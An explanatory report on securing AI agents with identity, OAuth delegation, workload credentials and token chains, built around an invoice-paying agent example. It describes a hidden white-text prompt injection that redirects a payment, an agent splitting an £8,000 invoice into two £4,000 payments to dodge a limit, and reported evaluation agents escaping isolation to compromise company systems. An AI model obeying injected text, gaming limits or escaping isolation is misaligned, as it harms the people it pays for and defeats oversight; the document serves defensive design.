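# Using existing computer-security mechanisms for AI agents: identity and access management, attestation, protected storage and logging

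## AI agents and what computer security already offers

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop, letting the model choose and use tools until a task is complete. A tool is any function the program can call, such as searching a mailbox, running a command or sending a payment. A chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, whereas an agent carries out the action itself, often with that person's files, accounts and permissions. A bad choice by the model can therefore cost money before anyone has looked at it.

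For more than fifty years, computer security has dealt with programs that nobody can fully trust. It offers identity and access management, which determines who may do what; sandboxes, which confine a program to a restricted environment; network traffic controls; attestation, which gives outsiders signed evidence of what software a machine has loaded; protected storage for secrets; and audit logs. How much these mechanisms help with AI agents depends on which parts of an agent they can be applied to.

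### The agent loop

The language model in an AI agent only turns text into text. Actions such as opening a file or moving money are carried out by the harness, the ordinary software around the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines a harness by four elements, all of which must operate while the task runs: a loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the model's input, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks.

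1. The harness builds the input. It puts together the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps.
2. The model processes this input and proposes a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and its arguments: for a payment, the amount and the account number.
3. The harness reads the proposed call and runs it.
4. The harness adds the result to the input, and the loop begins again. It ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the harness reaches a maximum number of steps.

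Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, write this loop as a short algorithm. The user's request, the model's outputs and the tool results all go into a single growing list of messages. This is important for security because an email that the agent opened two steps ago sits in the same list as the user's instructions.

The natural place for a rule is between steps 2 and 3. The proposed call is still only text at that point, so the harness can check it against a rule and refuse to run it. Because the rule is ordinary code, it gives the same result for the same call, whatever led the model to propose it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, uses the term "action boundary" for the interfaces through which an agent reaches protected resources. It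 argues that security rules belong at this boundary and that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs.

An instruction to the model, such as "never pay an unknown account", does not do the same job because it is just more text for the model to take into account. Pirch and colleagues point out that later text can override it.

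The service that the tool contacts can also enforce rules. For example, a bank can refuse a payment regardless of what the harness sends. This matters because the harness often runs on a machine that the agent can partly control. An agent with a tool for running commands may be able to edit the harness's settings, but it has no control over the bank's computers.

Wherever the check happens, the call must describe the action in enough detail for a rule to evaluate it. An agent that pays through a dedicated interface produces a call that includes the amount and payee, but one that operates the bank's website with a mouse pointer produces a click at some position on a screen. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) warn in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that rules written at the level of clicks and keystrokes are brittle.

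### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose Alice works in a company's accounts department and may pay up to £5,000 per invoice. She uses an agent that reads invoices from her email, checks a supplier database and pays through the bank's interface. An invoice for £4,200 arrives as an attachment. It contains a line of white text on a white background, with the message that the supplier has changed banks and a request to pay the new account. Alice would never notice this line, but the harness extracts text whatever its colour and includes it in the model's input. If the model follows the instruction, its next tool call will pay a thief through a well-formed request that is within Alice's limit.

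Text of this kind is called a prompt injection. It sits in the material an agent reads, and the model follows it as if it came from its user. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives a similar example, in which a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction for a recruiter's system to approve it for interview.

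The comparison with SQL injection in that title shows why prompt injection is hard to prevent. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes in advance which part of a request is the command, so that nothing a visitor types can count as one. A language model has no such division between commands and data. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, wherever they came from. Developers can make an attack less likely to succeed by training a model to give priority to its user's instructions, or by marking outside text as data. But David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises designers to concentrate on limiting what a manipulated model can do. On this view, the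 model is an "inherently confusable" deputy, a program that outsiders can trick into using its legitimate authority for them.

Alice's £5,000 limit does not stop this payment, because £4,200 is below it. A rule that the receiving account must match the one in the supplier database would stop it, provided the agent cannot edit the database.

### Permissions, and the component that checks them

The vocabulary for such rules comes largely from the 1970s. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes what the US Air Force would need to let people with different security clearances share one computer. The hard case was a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run programs. Locks and guards could not stop such a user, and every known team that had tried to break into the systems of the day had succeeded.

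Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The last requirement was a serious obstacle in practice. One commercial operating system that Anderson considered had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, including its supporting software, and most of the system ran with the hardware's memory checks switched off.

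Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined terms that are still in use. A principal is an entity to which a system grants permissions and therefore attributes actions. Authentication means verifying who is making a request, and authorization means deciding whether that party may do what it asks. When Alice logs in, the bank authenticates her, but it should still refuse a £6,000 payment that she isn't authorized to make.

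They also listed eight design principles. The best known is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job needs. The accounts agent has to read invoices, look up suppliers and make payments of up to £5,000. It doesn't need to delete email, change supplier records or run arbitrary commands, and withholding those permissions prevents an attacker from using them and the agent from misusing them by mistake. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, as Anderson did. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses anything not expressly permitted. Separation of privilege requires two keys for one lock, as when a second employee has to confirm a supplier's new bank details.

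Saltzer and Schroeder offered these as warnings, not guarantees. They observed that security is a negative requirement, since it means showing that no unauthorized path exists. They knew of no method that could show this for a large general-purpose system.

A security claim's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. Take the claim that an agent cannot pay more than £5,000 on one invoice. If the bank enforces the limit, the trusted computing base is the bank's systems. If the harness enforces it, the base is the harness, the operating system beneath it and the machine. If the limit is only written in the prompt, the base also includes the language model, and the claim holds only with some probability. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly refuses unauthorized requests 99% of the time, which leaves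 an attacker the remaining 1% to work on. No one can prove that a model will always apply a policy correctly, though engineers can sometimes prove this for a small piece of conventional code.

### Hashes and signatures

The reference monitor only controls access. Anderson assumed that the system had already identified its users, that someone guarded the machine and that communications were secure. Systems today rely largely on two cryptographic tools to meet such conditions.

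A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a sound function, it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. A company can therefore record the hash of its harness software today and compute it again next month. If the two match, the files are the same. A recorded hash of software or configuration is called a measurement. However, anyone can compute a hash, so comparing hashes won't detect an intruder who replaces both the files and the recorded value.

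A digital signature ties data to whoever signed it. The signer holds two mathematically related keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Signing software uses the private key and the hash of a message to produce the signature, which anyone with the public key can check. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the message is true, or that only the key's owner has the private key. If a dishonest supplier signs an invoice that already contains the white text, the signature is still valid.

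### Three threats

An outsider wrote the white text to manipulate the agent. Such an attacker only has to influence something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page, a document or a tool's output, and does not need a password or access to the model's internals. The defence is to assume that manipulation will sometimes succeed and to restrict what the agent can do as a result.

An agent can also do harm with no attacker present. Alice's agent might receive a genuine invoice for £8,000 and, when the bank rejects the payment for exceeding its limit on single payments, send two payments of £4,000. Each is within the limit, but together they defeat its purpose. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, lists this among the risks specific to agents. A model that nobody has tampered with may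 still exploit the literal wording of its task or pursue objectives its developers did not intend. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites a more drastic incident, in which agents under internal evaluation, with some of the model's safeguards reduced, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

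A filter that looks for malicious text can't stop this second threat, because there is no such text to find. Rules at the action boundary apply to both threats, since they don't depend on why the model proposed an action. But the rules must cover series of actions as well as single ones, and they must withstand a program already inside the system that tries one way around them after another.

The third threat comes from whoever runs the agent. Alice's company might rent it from a vendor that assures the bank its harness compares every account number with the supplier database. The vendor may have switched off that check or be running a cheaper model than it advertises. A hosting company's administrator could also alter the software without the vendor's knowledge. Access controls and sandboxes help little here because the suspected party administers them. The bank needs evidence that the operator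 cannot forge, such as a measurement signed by hardware with a key the operator cannot extract, or a log that reveals any later change. This worry predates agents. Saltzer and Schroeder remarked that users need to verify that they have reached the computer they expect, and Anderson feared that a manufacturer might leave a hidden "trap door" in an operating system that the Air Force had no means of inspecting.

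### Assumptions that agents strain

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIST's respondents widely agreed that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant to agents but will need adapting. Much of the difficulty is that security engineers can no longer take some things for granted.

Designers of conventional systems could assume that instructions and data are separate, or at least that good engineering could separate them. Prompt injection shows that a language model does not keep them apart. Banning agents from following any instructions found in documents would not solve the problem, because agents need to follow some of them. "Payment due in 30 days, quote reference 1182" is an instruction from an outsider, and Alice wants her agent to follow it. For Christodorescu and colleagues, the difference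 between a useful instruction and an attack depends on where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have trouble establishing where text came from. David C relays a simple rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Applied strictly to the accounts agent, the rule is secure but awkward. A supplier has no right to pay money out of the company's account, so the agent would lose the power to pay as soon as it opened an invoice, and some other component would have to make the payment.

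Conventional permissions are also designed for software that follows fixed code. The developer of a phone app knows what it does and requests the matching permissions, and anyone with the code can check whether the app needs them. An agent in effect composes a new program for each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. Under least privilege, the agent could access only that page and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. Restarting the agent with new permissions is safe, but it loses everything it has learned so far. Letting it continue means choosing new permissions when the model's input already contains untrusted text. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept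 paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need to take.

Finally, many systems assume that there is a person behind each login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords. If Alice does this, the bank's records will show that she paid the thief, but not whether she approved the payment or the agent made it alone. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. This is feasible inside a company that manages its own agents, but harder for a bank whose customers bring theirs, because the bank has little or no control over how those agents identify themselves and may not realise that it is dealing with one.

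## Identifying and authenticating an agent

The bank can check only a payment request's credential, which is a password, key or certificate meant to tie the request to a particular party. The kind of credential determines what anyone can later establish about the £4,200 payment and how quickly the company can stop further payments.

### Borrowed passwords

If Alice gives the agent her password, the bank cannot use its log to distinguish the agent's actions from hers, because both log in under her name. Timing or a network address might offer a hint, but not if the agent runs on her laptop and works at a normal human pace.

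The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes credential sharing as the most pressing security threat to agents today. Members of the foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, report that AI assistants at private equity firms log in to email and document stores as one of the partners while investigating possible acquisitions. Agents at insurance companies decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. An auditor who read the claim records would conclude that a human adjuster had decided each claim.

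Sharing a password also makes stolen accounts harder to spot. Security teams look for unusual behaviour, such as hundreds of lookups in a minute or activity at 3 a.m., and an agent in Alice's account may do both every day. The team must then accept false alarms or loosen its thresholds, which also helps a real thief. Changing the password to stop a misbehaving agent locks Alice out as well. The foundation wants companies to be able to revoke an agent's identity immediately without affecting the human's account.

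An agent can act as Alice even if she never tells it a password. NIST describes the common practice of running an agent on a personal computer under the user's account, which lets the agent impersonate the user and gives it broad access. If Alice is logged in to the bank in her browser, an agent that controls the browser is logged in too.

### What an API key proves

Many companies instead use an API key, a long random string that a service issues to a customer, whose programs then include it in every request. Its one advantage over a password is that the company can get a separate key for the agent, so the bank's log will no longer name Alice.

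But the bank learns only that the sender has a copy of the string. If the company registers key 17 for the accounts agent, an entry for key 17 could come from the agent, a developer who borrowed the key for a test, or a thief. Security engineers call such a key a bearer credential because it works for whoever holds it. NIST warns that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. A key also tends to give access to the whole service instead of one function, and a static key remains valid until someone replaces it.

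*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, calls static keys "an antipattern for agent identity". Such keys are still common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, cites another source's finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as parties with their own identities.

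Part of the reason is that most companies selling access to language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required API keys as of March 2026, according to the OpenID Foundation. Some customers run an extra gateway to keep those keys away from their agents. Another reason is haste, since identity teams report getting days rather than months to connect an agent. Replacing keys with access tokens, which an authorization server issues for a limited time, helps little if that time is long. The foundation's members found a production system whose tokens lasted four months.

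### Identity for a running program

Cloud operators faced a similar problem before agents existed, because thousands of their programs called one another with nobody present to type a password. They solved it with workload identity. A workload is a piece of running software, such as a process or a container (a packaged program with its own isolated files). Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon's cloud business, Okta and OpenAI, argue that an agent is a workload and can use the same mechanisms. The most established version of workload identity is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. An IETF working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is writing similar but more general standards.

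The process begins with a name. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry group, includes a sample SPIFFE ID for an invoice agent that would suit Alice's company:

`spiffe://example.com/ns/agents/roles/invoice-agent`

The part after the double slash, `example.com`, is the trust domain, the set of systems whose identities a single authority vouches for. The rest is a path that the company chooses. Under the IETF draft, each agent has exactly one such identifier, which must stay the same for as long as the identity exists because permissions and audit records refer to it. The identifier alone doesn't prove who sent it, since it isn't secret and any program can send it.

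Before issuing a credential, the identity service checks the program requesting it. In SPIRE, the standard implementation of SPIFFE, a small background program on each machine does this. According to Otsuka and colleagues, it compares facts such as the process's operating-system account, container image hash and cloud machine with the values an administrator has registered for that identifier. A rogue process on the same machine can't obtain the invoice agent's credential just by requesting it, because its account or image won't match. But an intruder who controls the operating system could falsify these facts, so high-risk deployments may also require evidence from the hardware.

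If the checks succeed, the service issues a short-lived certificate or token. A certificate is a signed statement that links the identifier to a public key until a given time. The agent's software holds the matching private key. The bank can verify the certificate's signature if it has the issuing authority's public key, and neither side has to store a shared password.

Shortly before the credential expires, the software requests a new one and the service repeats its checks. Automatic renewal prevents outages caused by someone forgetting to renew a credential, which are common. It also gives the company a simple way to cut an agent off, which is to refuse the next renewal. However, the agents now depend on the identity service, and if it goes down for longer than a credential lasts, every agent that relies on it stops working.

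Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model have no access to these credentials, a rule that ordinary workloads never needed. The harness attaches the credentials after the model proposes a call, so they are never in the model's input and an injected instruction can't make the model reveal them.

### Proving possession of the key

A certificate isn't secret either, so the agent must also show that it has the private key. The most common method is mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS both sides present one, and each uses its private key to sign data specific to that connection. Someone who records the exchange can't reuse the signature, because the next connection will need a signature over different data.

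Mutual TLS identifies only the two ends of one connection. Suppose Alice's company sends all payment requests through a gateway that inspects them. The gateway ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens its own to the bank, so the bank authenticates the gateway and doesn't see which agent made the request.

For such cases, the WIMSE group is developing workload proof tokens, which travel with the request. For each request, the agent's software signs a token containing the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the agent's identity token. The bank checks the signature with the public key in the identity token. It can also reject a request whose number it has already seen, which stops anyone from replaying an old request.

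DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) does much the same for access tokens. The authorization server binds the token to a public key, and the sender must use the matching private key to sign a fresh proof for each request. NIST recommends DPoP as a defence against many kinds of token theft. The DPoP signature covers the request's method and address but not its body, which would normally contain a payment's amount and account number. Another WIMSE method, based on the HTTP Message Signatures standard, includes a hash of the body, so a compromised gateway that changed the account number would invalidate the signature.

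A company can adopt SPIFFE and still have credentials that work for anyone who copies them, because one of SPIFFE's formats, the JWT-SVID, is a bearer token.

### How much a short lifetime helps

Suppose a thief copies a bearer credential at the moment of issue and makes ten calls a second with it.

| Credential valid for | Minutes of exposure | Calls at ten a second |
|---|---:|---:|
| One year | 525,600 | 315,360,000 |
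| Four months (120 days) | 172,800 | 103,680,000 |
| One hour | 60 | 36,000 |
| Five minutes | 5 | 3,000 |

Shortening a credential's lifetime from a year to five minutes cuts the exposure time by a factor of 105,120. This helps greatly against the most common kind of theft, in which somebody finds a credential in an old log file or backup, because a five-minute credential will have expired by then.

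A short credential lifetime helps much less against a thief who uses the credential immediately. If each of those 3,000 calls were a payment at Alice's limit of £5,000, they would total £15 million. To prevent that, the bank needs to cap total payments or require proof of possession, which makes a copied credential fail without its key. An intruder who stays on the agent's machine can also take each new credential as it arrives.

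Kasselman and colleagues present short credential lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation, in which a service tells others to stop accepting a credential before it expires. The OpenID Foundation wants both tokens that last minutes for most agent operations and a way to invalidate them immediately. The foundation has the better case for an agent that can move money, since a program can make many transfers in five minutes.

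None of this would have stopped the payment to the thief in the white-text invoice example. The agent requesting that payment is the real one, with a fresh certificate and its own private key, so the harness would sign the fraudulent request just as it would a legitimate one. Otsuka and colleagues write that current mechanisms authenticate an agent's container but not its content, meaning the model, its instructions and the intent behind its next action.

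### What counts as the same agent

Suppose the bank approved the accounts agent in March. Since then the company has changed the model, rewritten the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and added a tool. The agent has also saved months of notes about suppliers in its memory. Its SPIFFE ID hasn't changed, but it may now handle a suspicious invoice quite differently.

A hash of an agent's code is not enough to identify the agent, because the agent's behaviour can change while its code stays the same, for instance when a vendor updates the model it calls. The Coalition for Secure AI lists a related threat, in which an attacker replaces the approved model and the agent keeps using its old credentials.

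One remedy is to make the identity depend on the agent's contents. A framework proposed by Otsuka and colleagues puts a hash of the model's parameters and the software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This would expose a swapped model, but it is hard to extend to everything that matters. Memory can change with every task, so including it would mean a new identity each time. A company that rents its model from a vendor can't hash parameters it never sees. An unchanged model can also respond differently to the same input, so the bank can't tell from a matching hash what the agent will do.

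The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a looser arrangement in which the agent keeps one name for its whole life, and its credential carries separate claims about its current code, model version and tools. A service can then set rules based on those claims. For example, the bank might let any version of the invoice agent read a balance but let only versions it has reviewed make payments. For riskier agents, the coalition would also require a signed list of approved components and a check at run time that the loaded model matches it. This seems more workable than a new identity for every change, because the company can update its agent without registering it again everywhere, and the bank still learns of the change. However, somebody has to decide which changes are important enough to report, and a one-line edit to the system prompt could matter more than a new model.

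The OpenID Foundation thinks an agent's identity should cover its behavioural configuration as well as its software, but says existing frameworks cannot represent this. It also lists as an open question whether an agent keeps its identity after an update. In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask the public whether the data that identifies an agent should be fixed or vary with the task, and whether an identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries.

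Copies raise another difficulty. At the end of the month, Alice's company might start forty copies of the accounts agent to clear a backlog. The copies have the same model, instructions and tools, but each reads different invoices, and only one opens the invoice with the white text.

If each running copy of the agent (an instance) has its own identity, the company can tell from the log which one paid the thief and stop that copy while the other thirty-nine continue. But the bank would have to deal with names that appear and vanish within an hour. Limits would also be easy to evade. A cap of ten payments an hour per identity allows four hundred an hour across forty copies, and anyone who can start more copies can raise that total.

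If the identity belongs to the deployment, the configured agent that all forty are copies of, the bank can write rules for one stable name and limit the copies' combined total. But the bank can't tell the copies apart in its log unless the log also records which key each one used. If the bank identifies only the owner, it knows which company is responsible, which may be what it cares about most in a dispute, but it can't block the accounts agent without also blocking the company's other agents.

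These identities serve different purposes, and a system can record all of them. SpruceID, a company that sells digital identity software, told NIST that an agent's identity should be persistent and bound to the organisation that owns it, while its permissions should be short-lived and specific to a task. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a lasting identity for the agent and a separate one for each instance, with permissions and audit records tied to the instance. Its paper also lets groups of collaborating agents share one service account, which fits poorly with its advice to eliminate shared accounts. For the accounts agent, a sensible division would attach payment limits to the deployment, log entries to the instance and legal responsibility to the company.

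### Agents from outside the organisation

A SPIFFE ID is useful inside Alice's company because the company controls the authority that issues it, but the bank has no particular reason to trust that authority. The bank could register each customer's agents and keys in advance, which gives strong assurance but is slow and doesn't scale to agents it has never dealt with. Or it could accept signed, short-lived credentials from issuers it trusts and decide case by case. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests giving unknown agents conservative permissions by default, such as read-only access.

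This leaves the bank to decide which issuers to trust. Google's A2A protocol, which agents use to communicate, lets an operator publish an "agent card", a file listing the agent's name, skills and authentication requirements. The operator can sign the card, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that nobody else vouches for its contents, so a dishonest operator can publish false information. The OpenID Foundation favours a system in which authorities that both sides trust publish signed information about their members. It recommends its own standard, OpenID Federation, as one way to build this, and acknowledges that such a system would not address prompt injection.

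Consumers' own agents are even harder to identify, because there may be no organisation behind them to issue an identity. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of looking at agent credentials bound to the agent's user. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is easier.

### The state of standards

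In February 2026, a NIST concept paper proposed a project to demonstrate how companies can identify and authorize agents with existing standards, including SPIFFE and OAuth, the standard behind most access tokens. The project would start with agents inside enterprises and address outside agents from untrusted sources later. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November, reports that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses and describes the project as still planned. In October, NIST also published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series that began in August.

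The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues is more detailed. It describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a set of functions that a company can spread over several products. The base layer consists of identifiers, credentials and the process for issuing them. Authentication and authorization build on that layer, monitoring comes next, and written policy and compliance checks apply to the whole system. By design, the draft proposes no new protocols. It uses SPIFFE and WIMSE to establish which agent is calling and OAuth to give the agent permissions. It also requires tamper-evident audit records that name both the agent and any user it acts for.

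Its scope also excludes some hard problems, including how to turn a request such as "pay this month's invoices" into a list of permissions and how to define a common format for policies. In the earlier version that Otsuka and colleagues examined, the security considerations section read "TODO Security". The July 2026 version mostly refers readers to the security sections of the standards it builds on, and its own security section does not analyze threats specific to agents.

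By 9 September 2026 the WIMSE working group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means that the group has taken the text as a starting point and will revise it, but it does not make the text a standard.

Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and WIMSE as ready for production and report that Block, a payments company, uses them together with OAuth. They give OAuth itself only a partial pass for agents, because it works well when one party delegates authority to another but has no established way to verify a longer chain of delegation.

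## Delegating a user's authority to an agent

A certificate can identify the agent to the bank, but it doesn't give the agent the right to spend the company's money. Alice may spend up to £5,000 per invoice, and the agent needs a way to show that she has delegated some of that authority to it. Most services handle this with OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to see your calendar. OAuth gives the agent an access token instead of Alice's password. The token is a short piece of data that the bank accepts as proof of permission.

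### How the agent gets a token

Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth's authorization code flow when an agent acts for a user. An authorization server, which in this example belongs to the bank, issues the tokens.

1. The harness opens Alice's browser at the authorization server, with a request that names the agent, the service it wants to use and the permissions it wants.
2. Alice logs in there, preferably with a passkey or another method that a fake website can't capture.
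3. The server shows Alice what the agent has requested, and she approves it.
4. The server redirects her browser to the agent with a one-time authorization code.
5. The harness sends the code directly to the server and proves the agent's own identity, for example with its SPIFFE certificate. The server replies with an access token.
6. The harness attaches the token to each payment request, and the bank's payment service checks it before paying anyone.

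The code in step 4 passes through the browser, where other software might copy it. Anyone who copied it would still fail at step 5 without the agent's private key. Many deployments add a check called PKCE, in which the harness generates a secret at the start, sends only its hash with the first request, and sends the secret itself when it redeems the code.

How the payment service checks a token depends on the token's format. A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a signed list of fields, so the service can verify the signature without contacting the authorization server. An opaque token is a string with no readable fields, so the service has to query the authorization server to find out what the token represents and whether it is still valid. Checking a signature is faster, but it doesn't show whether Alice has revoked the token.

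### What the token permits

These are the main fields of a JWT access token for the accounts agent:

| Field | Value | What the bank's check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | Alice | Using Alice's approval to reach a colleague's accounts |
| `client_id` | The accounts agent | Mistaking the agent's payments for Alice's own |
| `aud` (audience) | The bank's payment service | Using a token meant for another service, such as the supplier database |
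| `scope` | View balances, make payments | Changing account settings |
| `exp` (expiry) | 10:05 today | Using an old copy found in a log |

An OAuth scope is a short label, such as `payments:create`, that can't specify an amount or a payee. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests replaces the label with a structured description that can include both. The agent could request permission to pay one supplier up to £4,200 into a specified account, and the bank would refuse anything else.

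This stops the white-text invoice attack if the harness takes the account number from the supplier database and makes the request before the model reads the invoice, because the hidden text then can't change the permission. If the harness makes the request afterwards, the request may contain the thief's account number, and Alice may well approve an eight-digit number that she has no reason to recognise.

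Even a detailed token reflects only the information the server had when it issued it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that standard OAuth tokens don't account for what the agent has already done, or restrict how it combines permitted actions. A £5,000 limit per payment therefore doesn't stop the agent from paying an £8,000 invoice in smaller amounts. Similarly, a token that allows an agent to read documents and send email doesn't stop it from emailing a confidential document to an outsider.

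### Acting for Alice or as Alice

Delegation means giving another party part of one's authority while both remain identifiable. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, contrasts this with impersonation, where the service can't distinguish the agent from the user. A token that names only the user lets the agent impersonate the user, while one that also names the agent lets it act as the user's delegate.

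An impersonation token can be just as restricted as a delegation token. For example, it might last a minute and work only once. But a delegation token also names the agent, so the bank can tell the agent's actions from the user's, which it couldn't do if they shared a password. The bank can then apply stricter rules to agents than to people. The OpenID Foundation (2025) notes that agents operating websites through a browser effectively impersonate their users and bypass the controls built into programming interfaces.

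*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect so that a service can verify whether it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether that person has given it the necessary permissions. One token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third, the delegation token, links the two and states what the user permits.

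The proposed agent credential can also describe what the agent can't do. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can't process video, so it ignores a specialist's recorded assessment, bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the agent's credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked for a human to review the recording. This works only if somebody describes the agent accurately and the portal trusts that description.

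### Passing work to a second agent

Suppose the £4,200 invoice comes from abroad. The accounts agent passes it to a currency agent, which finds a good exchange rate and asks a payment agent to send the money. Alice's authority has now been delegated three times, and she has dealt with only the first agent.

Each agent could simply hand its token to the next, but then all of them would have the accounts agent's full permissions. Token exchange, which Jones and colleagues standardised, lets each agent obtain a new token instead. The currency agent sends the authorization server the token it received from the accounts agent, along with proof of its own identity. It also states which service it wants to call and what scope it needs. The server checks both credentials. It can also look for a field named `may_act`, which lists who is allowed to act for Alice. If everything is in order, the server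 issues a token addressed to the payment agent. The payment agent then makes an exchange of its own, and the bank eventually receives something like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "currency-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "accounts-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost name in the `act` field is the current actor, the agent making the request, and each earlier agent is nested one level deeper. Under the standard, the bank may base its decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor. The earlier names are "informational only", so the bank is not supposed to refuse a payment because it distrusts the currency agent.

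Permissions should shrink along the way, or at least never grow. If S(n) is the set of actions open to the agent at hop n, the rule is:

S(n+1) ⊆ S(n)

The accounts agent might be able to view balances and pay any supplier up to £5,000. It could let the currency agent pay only this supplier, up to £4,200, and the currency agent could let the payment agent do so only once. An attacker who took over the payment agent could then make only one payment, to this supplier. But if the accounts agent has already accepted the thief's account number as the supplier's, narrowing the later permissions in this way won't stop the money from going to the thief.

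Token exchange doesn't ensure that an agent's scope stays within what earlier agents in the delegation chain held. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) observes that an agent only requests a scope, and the authorization server may grant one that exceeds those limits. A well-configured server would refuse, but the standard leaves this to the server's policy.

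### What the bank can verify after three hops

| Question | Can the bank tell from the token? |
|---|---|
| Did a trusted server issue the token for this service, and is it unexpired? | Yes |
| Is the payment agent really making the request? | Only if it proves possession of a key tied to the token |
| Did the other two agents pass the task on? | Only on the authorization server's word |
| What could each of them do? | No, the token gives only the final scope |
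| Did permissions shrink at each hop? | No |
| Does Alice still consent? | No, the bank would have to ask the authorization server |
| Did Alice want this payment? | No |

The bank's server could look up most of the missing history if it handled every exchange, but this is much harder when the three agents belong to different companies. In its March 2026 response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation describes a four-hop chain in which the request may identify only "Agent D" to the last service. Services also lack an established way to verify such a chain and, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, a common vocabulary for permissions. If one company calls a permission `payments:create` and another calls its own `treasury.write`, a program can't determine which is narrower.

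Several drafts from 2026 try to fill these gaps. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that the `act` field records who took part but not what limits applied at each hop, and that the delegating agent never confirms the record cryptographically. They propose a new field, `delegation_chain`. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six versions of the actor record, some of which disclose only part of the chain. A company may prefer one of these if it doesn't want the bank to know all its software suppliers.

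Other designs build the shrinking rule into the token itself. The OpenID Foundation white paper mentions macaroons, a token format from 2014. A macaroon relies on a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without the key. The bank starts with a secret key K and computes a tag for the token:

t(0) = H(K, token identifier)

Whoever holds the token can add a restriction, such as "only this supplier", and compute a new tag with the old one as the key:

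t(1) = H(t(0), "only this supplier")

The holder then passes on the restriction and t(1), but keeps t(0) secret. The next agent can add another restriction in the same way. It can't remove the first one, because that would require t(0), which nobody can work out from t(1). The bank knows K, so it can recompute the whole series and check the final tag.

None of these steps requires contacting the issuer, which helps when agents delegate quickly or across networks. Token exchange is slower because each hop needs a call to the authorization server, but that server can apply one policy to every request and refuse to issue further tokens once Alice withdraws her consent.

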